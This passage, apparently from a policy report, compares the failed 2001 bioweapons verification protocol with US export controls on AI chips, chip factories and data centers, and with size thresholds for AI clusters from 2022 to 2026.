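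Several governments rehearsed visits at home. Britain ran a program of practice compliance inspections, and the UN (1994) published Britain's summary report during the conference that created the Ad Hoc Group. Canada gave the Ad Hoc Group a paper on a practice visit to a defense research establishment. Germany reported on two trial visits in September 1999, according to a document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The five Nordic countries tested a declaration form, which identified 50 sites across the region. They concluded that the answers gave a general picture of each country's research and production.

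Rehearsals can test procedures, including ways to protect trade secrets. They are weak evidence of whether visitors could judge what a site was for, because a host that volunteers usually has nothing to hide. Iraq was a harder test. Inspectors there had far greater powers than Tóth's visitors would have had, and they still needed four years to build a strong case about Al Hakam.

### Why the United States said no

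The Ad Hoc Group met again on July 23, 2001. Within two days, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed Tóth's draft as the basis for a final agreement. On July 25 the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the group that the United States could not support it, even with changes.

Mahley's main argument in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was about the number of facilities. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands that were potentially relevant, and perhaps tens of thousands. Their number and locations kept changing, so no inventory would stay complete. The declared sites would be an almost random selection, and visitors would see only a random sample of those, which Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also take place in the countries he thought least likely to be making weapons.

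Stricter inspections would not have satisfied him either. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not yield useful, accurate or complete information.

Mahley also expected the visits to do harm. A drug plant's total capacity can reveal how large a market the company expects, and the arrangement of its equipment can show how it keeps costs down. A company could hide these details, but a competitor or hostile government might then present the secrecy as a sign of guilt. The United States had the largest biodefense program of any country at the talks, and he said that declarations detailed enough to stop a cheat from hiding weapons work would put American secrets at risk.

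### What the defenders answered

Pearson and colleagues replied that the draft was meant to cover only the most relevant sites, not every site that could be misused. The surveys had put the number of these relevant sites in the tens for a typical European country. Both estimates could be right, because Mahley was counting sites that someone could divert to weapons work, while Pearson and colleagues were counting sites that met the triggers. But none of the surveys they cited covered the United States, so they could not say how many American sites would meet the triggers.

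A deeper disagreement concerned what the declarations were for. Mahley wanted a system that would uncover secret programs, or at least deter them. Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the group's mandate did not mention uncovering illicit activity. They expected the protocol to build confidence gradually, as governments compared declarations with other information and asked about discrepancies. Without the protocol, governments had only patchy voluntary reports and no right to visit a suspicious site.

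That is a good answer to the charge that the protocol would achieve nothing, but a weaker one to Mahley's complaint about deterrence, since a government could leave a secret laboratory off the list. The protocol would then help only if someone else learned of the laboratory and persuaded the council to act. Pearson and colleagues thought a government planning to cheat would probably not join at all.

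They had a stronger case on trade secrets, because people had raised the same fear about chemical inspections before 1997 and, they wrote, it had not come true. They also observed that the United States had pushed for fewer declarations of biodefense and production sites and was now complaining that the list was incomplete.

Some Americans agreed with them. Two weeks earlier, at the House hearing *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), where Mahley testified, a witness named Leonard had conceded that the protocol had flaws but argued that completing it would make the country safer.

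American support would not have guaranteed a treaty. China, Iran, Pakistan and Libya had all criticized Tóth's draft that spring, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, and China's objections included the triggers. The European Union, Russia, Brazil and others expressed disappointment at the American decision, Rissanen (2001) reported in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, but the talks ended without a protocol.

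### No useful quantity and no settled list

Mahley argued that the chemical treaty was the wrong model. He said economics limited production of the ingredients of chemical weapons to a small number of plants, which needed recognizable equipment because the ingredients were toxic and corrosive. A government's failure to declare such a plant would, in his view, be suspicious in itself. Pearson and colleagues replied that the chemical treaty doesn't cover everything either. It exempts small quantities, for example, and Iraq had shown that a country could make chemical agents when it needed them instead of keeping a stockpile.

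They were right that the chemical rules have gaps, but those rules can fall back on tonnage, as with the 200-tonne threshold for plants that handle no listed chemical. A nerve agent arsenal weighs tonnes, so a plant's output is some indication of risk. The biological negotiators had no equivalent figure. Their draft used quantities mainly to make biodefense work more open. Laboratories would report how much listed material they had held, in ranges such as up to 10 grams or 10 to 50 grams, but no amount was forbidden in itself.

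The general-purpose criterion still applied, so a stock without a peaceful justification was illegal whatever its size. But a vaccine laboratory can easily justify holding a few grams of anthrax, which is enough to start a very large culture.

Without a tonnage rule, the draft relied more heavily on its list of agents, which was partly the result of bargaining. The list included *Brucella suis*, a bacterium that infects pigs and people, but left out its close relative *Brucella abortus*, which infects cattle. The draft warned that unlisted agents could also matter. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel (equipment and supplies). The 2001 list covered toxins and diseases of people, animals and plants, so it would have excluded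 a microbe that damaged only fuel or equipment.

### The talks since 2022

After 2001, members still relied on voluntary annual reports on subjects such as biodefense programs, maximum-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. Some also invited visitors. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes a 2015 exercise in which experts from three countries visited five sites. In August 2016, Germany opened a microbiology research site in Munich to foreign officials and independent experts to increase confidence that its military research was defensive. Such visits can reassure governments about the host country, but a country with something to hide need not offer one.

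In 2022 the members set up a new working group on strengthening the treaty. Compliance and verification together are one of its seven topics, which also include scientific developments and international cooperation. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that the decision to create the new group does not affect the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate.

Negotiators had agreed on about 70 percent of the new group's draft by February 2026 (CBW Events, 2026). The draft was in its seventh revision by August 27 (document catalogue in CBW Events, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*). The group was still meeting in December, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it the treaty provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

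## Export rules for AI chips, chip factories and data centers (2022–2026)

The biological protocol needed the agreement of more than 50 governments, but the United States could write export rules for AI hardware on its own, and it has rewritten them almost every year since 2022. On October 7 of that year, BIS (2022) restricted sales to China of advanced chips, the machines that make them and computers that contain them. It also restricted ordinary goods meant for Chinese supercomputers or advanced chip factories.

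BIS listed chips by technical limits. Exporting a chip above those limits to China required a license, whoever the buyer was, and officials would normally refuse it. Many older controls applied only if the exporter knew that the goods would help a weapons program. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defense industries, made it harder to tell which goods were for forbidden uses. The limits also covered chips made in foreign factories with certain American technology or software.

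### A supercomputer defined by speed and volume

The October rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit numbers), "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". A petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s.

An H100 has a peak of about 34 trillion FLOP/s in double precision and 67 trillion in single precision, so about 3,000 of them meet the definition by either measure (100,000 ÷ 34 or 200,000 ÷ 67). They would draw roughly 3 MW. Newer accelerators with higher single-precision performance reach the threshold with fewer chips. The single-precision option also covers chips with no 64-bit circuits, which the 2006 formula did not count.

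The volume limit is 1,178 cubic meters, exactly enough for 400 racks that are each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet tall. Without this limit, an official could count all the computers on a university campus as one supercomputer. The limit restricts the definition to machines packed closely enough to work on one task, so it substitutes for a test of how well the chips are connected.

In effect, the clause applies only above a certain chip density, and operators can change the density of their facilities. Suppose each rack, with its share of the aisles and headroom, takes up 9 cubic meters, so about 130 racks fit in the envelope. With four eight-chip servers per rack, they hold 4,160 H100s and exceed the limit. With two servers per rack, they hold 2,080 and fall below it. Housing the same number of chips at the lower density takes a bigger hall and longer cables, but the chips could do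 nearly the same work.

An exporter who knows that specified chips or computers are for a Chinese supercomputer needs a license to supply them, even though many of these items could otherwise go to China without one. "Knows" has the broad meaning described earlier. The rule applies to items for building, installing, operating or repairing the machine. An ordinary server processor could therefore go to a Chinese office without a license but would need one to go to a supercomputer center, even as a spare part. A warning from BIS can also trigger the requirement, as with other catch-all controls.

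BIS also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organizations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers whose purchases require special licenses. One was the National University of Defense Technology, which had used American parts to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers. American officials believed these machines were used for nuclear weapons work.

### A chip factory defined by its products

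Chip factories posed the familiar dual-use problem, because many of the machines that print, etch and coat advanced chips can also make older ones. BIS defined the restricted factories by their output. A factory in China counted if it made any of the following:

- logic chips, which do calculations, with transistors that rise above the chip's surface or with a production process of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer
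- NAND flash memory, which stores data without power, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed) of 18 nanometers or less

This test depends on how the chips are made rather than what they are for. A factory making 14-nanometer chips would count whether it made phone processors or missile guidance chips. The test is also more practical than one based on purpose, because an engineer can examine a finished chip and determine how it was made.

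| What the exporter knows about the Chinese factory | What needs a license under the factory rule |
|---|---|
| It makes chips on the list above | Any item under American export law, including an ordinary pump |
| It makes chips, but the exporter does not know which kind | Equipment, materials, software and technology in the semiconductor section of the control list |
| It makes only older chips | Nothing, although some listed machines need a license anyway |

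Under catch-all controls, an exporter who does not know how an item will be used usually needs no license. Under the rule in the middle row, that exporter must apply for one, which gives it a reason to find out and the factory a reason to tell it. BIS used the same approach for Americans who help Chinese factories with goods from other countries.

The original text did not define "facility", and a company may have several production lines on one campus, only one of them advanced. BIS later clarified that the word means the building where the advanced production takes place and does not cover later steps, such as packaging and testing, that leave the chip's technology level unchanged. The narrower meaning lets suppliers keep serving an older line in a neighboring building. It also makes it important to know whether machines or half-finished wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) move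 between buildings, which a supplier may find hard to see.

Officials judged license applications case by case for factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries, and presumed denial for the others. A later rule created an exception for limited exports to less advanced factories and added eight warning signs for exporters, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

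### What BIS expected each rule to cost

BIS forecast how many additional license applications each part of the 2022 rule would produce in a year.

| Part of the rule | Applies because of | Forecast applications a year |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and computers containing them | The item | 1,600 |
| Advanced chip-making machines | The item | 50 |
| Goods for advanced chip factories | The end use | 25 |
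| Goods for supercomputers | The end use | 5 |
| Help from Americans to chip factories | The activity | 5 |

BIS rounded the total to 1,700. On these figures, the list of chips would produce 320 times as many applications as the supercomputer rule. The list applies to every sale of a covered chip, including sales to banks and carmakers. The supercomputer rule adds only goods that are not on the list and that the exporter knows are for one of a few supercomputers.

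The supercomputer rule may stop more trade than the five applications suggest, because an exporter who knows that a sale is for a Chinese supercomputer, and that officials will probably refuse it, may not apply. BIS used the same reasoning in 2026, when it relaxed its policy on some chips and forecast 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply if they have a chance of approval.

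Officials can also use the end-use rule to restrict a product that is just below the list's limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay within those limits, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That summer the government agreed to grant licenses.

### New chip thresholds in 2023

The 2022 list covered a chip only if it was fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department announced two replacement rules, which Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) summarizes. One of them, BIS (2023), replaced the chip test with a simpler one that did not depend on how fast chips exchanged data.

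The new test uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is on the list. An H100's half-precision speed gives it a TPP of 990 × 16, or about 15,840. Multiplying by the number of bits makes the choice of number format matter much less, because a chip that doubles its speed when the numbers are half as long gets the same score.

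A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also on the list if its performance density (TPP divided by area in square millimeters) is 5.92 or more. This makes it harder for a designer to avoid the rule by splitting a restricted chip into smaller ones. For example, splitting an 800-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 6,000 in half gives two chips with a TPP of 3,000 each. Both are below the main threshold, but each still has a density of 7.5, so both are on the list. Another category covers somewhat weaker chips.

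Purpose still matters, because a chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. The exemption covers most gaming hardware, but it depends on the maker's intentions and advertising, much as the nuclear trigger list depends on whether an item was "especially designed". Contract chip factories have trouble applying the exemption because they make chips to other companies' designs. A rule on customer checks requires them to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data center chips unless they have specified grounds to conclude otherwise.

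The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to many more countries. License applications for most of these countries had a presumption of approval, but sales to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo faced a presumption of denial, wherever the buyer was located.

BIS had received 43 relevant sets of comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or stop lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed, but simplified the calculation and added five warning signs. It also defended issuing the 2022 rule without notice, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and parts.

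### Trusted data centers and the diffusion rule

Once chips needed licenses for much of the world, companies building data centers abroad faced an application for each purchase. From October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed officials to examine a data center operator once and then let it receive chips and other controlled equipment without a separate license each time. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give details of their customers and security measures, and that the host country would have to assure the U.S. government that the technology would be safe.

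The program defined which sites were trusted rather than which were restricted. An operator that wants chips quickly has a reason to disclose its customers, whereas the operator of a site under a treaty usually gains by disclosing as little as possible. The program's approach works only while the government controls something the operator needs.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI diffusion rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists its main parts: a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, new authorizations for data centers, new exceptions, and controls on the weights of closed AI models. Weights are a model's internal numbers, and a closed model is one whose developer has not published them.

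Many countries would have had a quota of computing capacity, measured in TPP. A company with a national authorization would have had its own allocation in that country, which would not have counted against the quota. BIS also had to decide who should apply, because different companies may own a data center's building, guard it, own the computers, protect their software or use them. It chose the owner of the computers. Any regulator of AI facilities faces the same choice, and the company that owns the chips may not be the one that knows what they are computing.

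Chip companies and European Union officials objected before the rule came out, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the controls applied "regardless of use case or cluster size" and also covered consumer products. BIS had said the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. SIA had a commercial interest in weaker controls, but it was right that a license requirement attached to a chip does not distinguish between a film studio and an AI laboratory. The rule's exceptions could reduce this problem but not remove it.

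Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal 18 months later also removed the export category for model weights.

### Law and proposals in December 2026

| Measure | Status | What decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for advanced chips | Law since 2022, revised 2023 | The chip's TPP and density, and the buyer's location and ownership |
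| Supercomputer and chip factory rules | Law since 2022, revised 2023 | The machine's speed and volume, or the factory's products |
| Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China | Law since January 15, 2026 | The chip's TPP and memory speed, and conditions on the sale |
| Licenses for chips in data centers that Chinese companies rent | Law since November 19, 2026 | The computing capacity supplied and the customer's ownership |
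| AI diffusion rule | Repealed without ever being enforced | Worldwide licenses and quotas |
| Size tiers for foreign purchases | Draft that news outlets described in March 2026 | Number of chips |
| Location checks on chips | Proposed in a 2025 bill | Where the chip is |

*Sales to China.* BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Nvidia H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, is below both limits. Exporters still need a license, and must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or exceed half the number of units shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen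 its remote users, and the applicant must list those from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The volume limit applies to a product's total sales to China, not to any one site. If American customers bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, and the limit would not stop one buyer from putting 100,000 of them in one hall. Such a hall would far exceed the threshold for a supercomputer. BIS therefore also changed the supercomputer rule so that officials can review these chips case by case even when they are for a supercomputer.

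A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. The new rule does not entirely reverse that advice, but controls the chips on their way to the data center.

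BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant volume" at a combined Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

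That threshold is low, since at the training speeds assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than three and a half years to do the 4 × 10^25 FLOP that 10,000 do in 100 days. It is based on the speed of the computers supplied, not the work done on them, so a customer that rents 800 H100s for a week appears to count the same as one that rents them for two years.

For this rule, BIS defines a data center by connection instead of volume. "Linked data centers" count as one if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 400 H100s to a Chinese company in each of two cities, neither site reaches the threshold alone, but if the sites are linked, their total processing performance is about 12.7 million and the rule applies. The definition also covers a company that divides a large cluster between two halls, although an inspector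 would have to study the network to see whether the two sites work as a unified whole.

The rule also covers a change of customer after the chips arrive. An operator that begins supplying a Chinese company above the threshold needs a license even if it took no part in the original purchase. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. A new tenant taking over a whole site, as happened at Colossus 1, would prompt a new assessment if the tenant's parent company were Chinese.

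The license requirement applies to chips for a data center with such customers, so it seems to also cover the chips there that serve other customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve the two groups.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show a user, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. This exemption is the rule's only test of what the computers do, and the hardest part to check. The operator has to investigate who owns its customers, but ownership records do not show whether a customer is training a recommender system or a chatbot.

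The March 2026 draft would have sorted purchases into tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 chips and raised the possibility of on-site inspection. The upper threshold matched the size of the world's leading system a year earlier. In November, Commerce instead based its main new controls on customers and countries.

The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. One method is for a server at a known place to send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Such a check could show that a chip had left the country its buyer declared, but not what it was computing or for whom.

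### Evidence on enforcement

In November 2026, BIS added a license requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Sales to companies with American owners are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule is the clearest official sign that restricted chips reach unauthorized buyers. Its opening contains no estimate of how many chips have been diverted, so it shows official concern but not the scale of the problem.

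EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records of an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia, and that lawmakers are asking whether U.S. officials mishandled it. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The inquiry does not establish that officials mishandled the case, but it concerns whether they acted on a suspected diversion, a question that better definitions would not have settled.

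Companies do most of the checking. Exporters, chip factories and data centers must investigate their customers, including whether companies in the embargoed countries indirectly own them. A cloud operator is better placed to do this than the computer makers of the 1990s because it deals with its customers continuously, but it also earns money from them. Besides threatening companies, BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower trade status.

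Companies also face uncertainty about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's current claims about these projects "significant but contestable." An operator that relied on the cloud advice of 2009 and 2014 may have believed it was acting lawfully, which would make it harder to prosecute based on its knowledge. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster encourages companies to address the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, among other points.

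Independent tests of the H200 take place before export, when American officials need no foreign permission. The tests can establish that a chip is no faster than its license allows. After delivery, BIS depends on the buyer to screen its users, and a site visit would presumably need Chinese consent, as it did in the late 1990s.

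## Size thresholds for AI clusters (2023–2026)

Export rules take effect when someone sells or ships a chip, so they do not cover an AI cluster that an American company builds in the United States. Governments and researchers who want oversight of such clusters have had to define them, and the main proposals since 2023 have done so by size.

### The American reporting rule

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the Commerce Department where the cluster was and how much computing power it had. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to a set of machines that met three conditions:

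- All the machines were in a single data center.
- The network connecting them ran at more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
- Together they had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Under the first condition, a company with many small sites did not have to add them together. The second distinguished a cluster from unrelated servers in the same building. For example, machines training a model with 100 billion weights might have to exchange a 16-bit update for every weight, many thousands of times. Each exchange would total 1.6 trillion bits, which take 16 seconds to send at 100 Gbit/s and about 27 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s office connection. The order also counted machines as connected if they were linked only through other machines, so a cluster could qualify even if some of its servers had no direct cable between them.

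The third condition depends on the chips' rated speed, regardless of whether they are in use or for what purpose. At half precision, 10^20 operations per second is about 101,000 H100-equivalents (10^20 ÷ 990 trillion per H100).

The order also required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, so each threshold covered some cases the other missed. A cluster exactly at the size threshold, running at half its peak speed, would reach 10^26 operations in 23 days. A cluster half as large would take 46 days. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but the developer would still have to report the training run.

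In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). It kept the computing threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the network threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center. BIS did not explain either change. The higher network threshold would have excluded many ordinary cloud servers, while typical H100 clusters, with 400 Gbit/s per accelerator, would still have qualified. Without the single-site condition, two campuses joined by a fast enough network could have counted as one cluster.

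Owners would have reported every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total.

Donald Trump revoked the executive order when he took office in January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. BIS had sent one mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024, but it never ran the quarterly system, so there is no record of how well the definition would have worked.

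### A limit of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 its staff published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building such a system. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it.

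The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. The chips count together if any one of the following is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The total network capacity between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s.
- They are networked to work on a job together.

The American order required all its conditions to hold, while any one of these conditions is enough. Seventeen H100s in a warehouse would form a covered cluster even if they were not plugged in. Two standard eight-chip servers in one building are exactly at the limit, and a third would exceed it.

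Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so home users would be unlikely to exceed it by accident. They also did not rely on a distinction between AI chips and other advanced chips, because they saw no clear boundary. Inspectors would monitor any hardware above the capacity limit that could be configured to train or run AI. Their examples include "every supercomputer", so the rules would cover a weather center as well as an AI laboratory.

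| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 | MIRI draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10^20 operations per second, about 101,000 H100s at half precision | More than 10^20 operations per second | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Connection | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s, or none if the chips are in one place |
| Location | One data center | Any | Any |
| Main duty | Report the site | Report every quarter | Move to a declared site and accept monitoring |
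| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | Never took effect | Proposal |

The American limit is about 6,300 times the draft treaty's, mainly because the limits had different goals. The American government wanted to know which companies could train the largest models. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from having enough unmonitored hardware to train a model even moderately large by 2025 standards.

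Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility. They would update their registers of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Governments would also be asked to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, which would make a site's purpose easier to judge, much as separate bases for nuclear and conventional bombers did. According to the accompanying notes, however, this may not be worth the inconvenience, because many data centers mix the two.

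### The presumption about purpose

The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that ability in a building or in a model that does not yet exist. The draft therefore states that AI development that exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

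Those limits apply to the total computation in a training run. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. A separate rule would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model.

Under this presumption, as under nuclear safeguards, inspectors would not have to prove intent. The presumption would also apply to developers with harmless aims. A hospital that trained a large diagnostic model without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, and the text provides no way to rebut this. The hospital would need an exception beforehand, which the treaty's technical body could authorize for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

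The presumption applies to training runs, not clusters. An unregistered cluster of 50 chips running an old chatbot would break the rules on declaring chips but not, by itself, be evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Is 16 too low?

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly to fit their training limits. Using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. People with unmonitored chips could therefore do small training runs, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

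One reader objected online that the limit of 16 H100s was far stricter than necessary. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and none had yet caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s running at half their half-precision speed would need almost 2,000 years to do that much computation. If the aim was to keep unmonitored developers about 50 years away from the leading models, a limit of 64 H100s would be enough, even allowing for better methods that might cut the computation tenfold (1,981 ÷ 4 ÷ 10 ≈ 50).

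MIRI's side replied that the two calculations started from different ceilings. The draft is meant to keep unmonitored developers below 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of the compute used in the largest runs. 64 chips would reach that ceiling in about six months, compared with two years in the other calculation. MIRI's side also noted that developers now train in 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed.

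The weaker part of the objection is the reader's allowance for better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability has fallen threefold each year, so a tenfold saving would take only about two years. If that trend continued, a developer with 64 H100s could match the largest 2025 models in under seven years by waiting for better methods before starting. One with 16 H100s would need about eight, so a limit of 16 instead of 64 would add little more than a year's delay. The choice of limit matters much more if research on better methods stops, which is why the draft also bans much of that research. Whether governments could enforce such a ban is a harder question than how many chips to allow.

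Scher and colleagues worry more that 16 may be too high, and suggest that the treaty's technical body might have to lower it to eight. A version of the draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book for general readers that argues for a halt, notes that the draft's limit is twice the figure the book calls clearly safe.

Smaller clusters are harder to detect, which is a reason to set a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding clusters below 100 may become quite difficult. Governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. The draft suggests that governments could start with the largest sites and work down, although this would give cheats more time to hide their chips.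 A limit of 16 chips would therefore cover some facilities that inspectors are unlikely to find.

### Why size is a weakening sign of purpose

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, the size limit must fall as fast to keep the same protection. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues concede that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2.

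Reaching the American threshold takes about 101,000 H100s, but only about 34,000 chips that are three times as fast. For the MIRI limit, the number falls from 17 to six. As chips get faster, ordinary buyers will therefore eventually cross any fixed limit, as they did with the MTOPS thresholds. BIS expected the number of companies above its thresholds to grow and noted that updating the technical conditions could limit that growth, which in practice would mean raising the thresholds. Better methods are a reason to lower them, however, and raising them to spare ordinary businesses lets more capable projects go unreported.

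The American order did not specify which number format to use when measuring a cluster's speed. Its threshold was about 101,000 H100s at half precision but about 51,000 at 8-bit precision. Chip makers also advertise speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, and on that basis 25,000 H100s would have met the threshold. The 2024 proposal excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it still left the format open. The MIRI draft avoids most of this problem by measuring clusters in total processing performance, the measure used in export controls, which gives an H100 nearly the same score in either format.

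Developers can divide training among several sites that work independently and combine their results only occasionally. This needs much less network capacity than a single cluster but is somewhat less efficient. Developers could have used it to avoid the single-site condition of the American order, and possibly the 300 Gbit/s condition of the proposed rule. The MIRI definition covers chips that work together even over a slow link, but an inspector would first have to discover that the chips were working together. The MIRI draft therefore forbids owners to split up clusters or rotate chips among sites to evade monitoring.

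*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues more broadly that size was never a good sign of danger. It says officials chose computing power because they can count it, then focused on the number instead of the harm they wanted to prevent. Its main example is Ukraine's military use of small AI models, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on computers roughly 14 times weaker than an Nvidia H200. No cluster threshold would cover the training of such systems. The paper also argues that governments easily renegotiate thresholds when industry objects, because nobody has specified which harm each number is meant to prevent. It cites the repeal of the AI diffusion rule and the approval of H200 sales to China.

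The point about small weapons is correct, but it does not undermine a rule aimed at the most capable general models, which still need large clusters. Gupta and Reddie would instead judge a system by its user's intent or by what it can do in live tests. This would be a better test of a finished model, but it would be hard to apply to a building where the model does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues say they too would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but that nobody can reliably predict them before training.

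### Laws that count megawatts

Some laws already define data centers by electricity demand, usually to manage the grid. A 2024 European Union regulation requires operators to report the energy use of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. A 2025 Texas law sets a default threshold of 75 MW for large customers and requires those connecting to the grid from 2026 to be able to cut their demand in an emergency. At roughly 1 kilowatt per H100, these thresholds correspond to about 500 and 75,000 chips. The EU regulation applies to data centers regardless of what they compute, and the Texas law applies to any large electricity consumer, including cryptocurrency mines.

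Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits comes closer to a test of purpose. It covers projects that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI work such as training and inference. That is enough power for about 100,000 H100s, which is almost the same threshold as in the order he had revoked. Because the order offers faster permits instead of imposing duties, developers have a reason to describe their projects as AI. The same wording in a safety rule would give them a reason to describe their projects as general cloud data centers.

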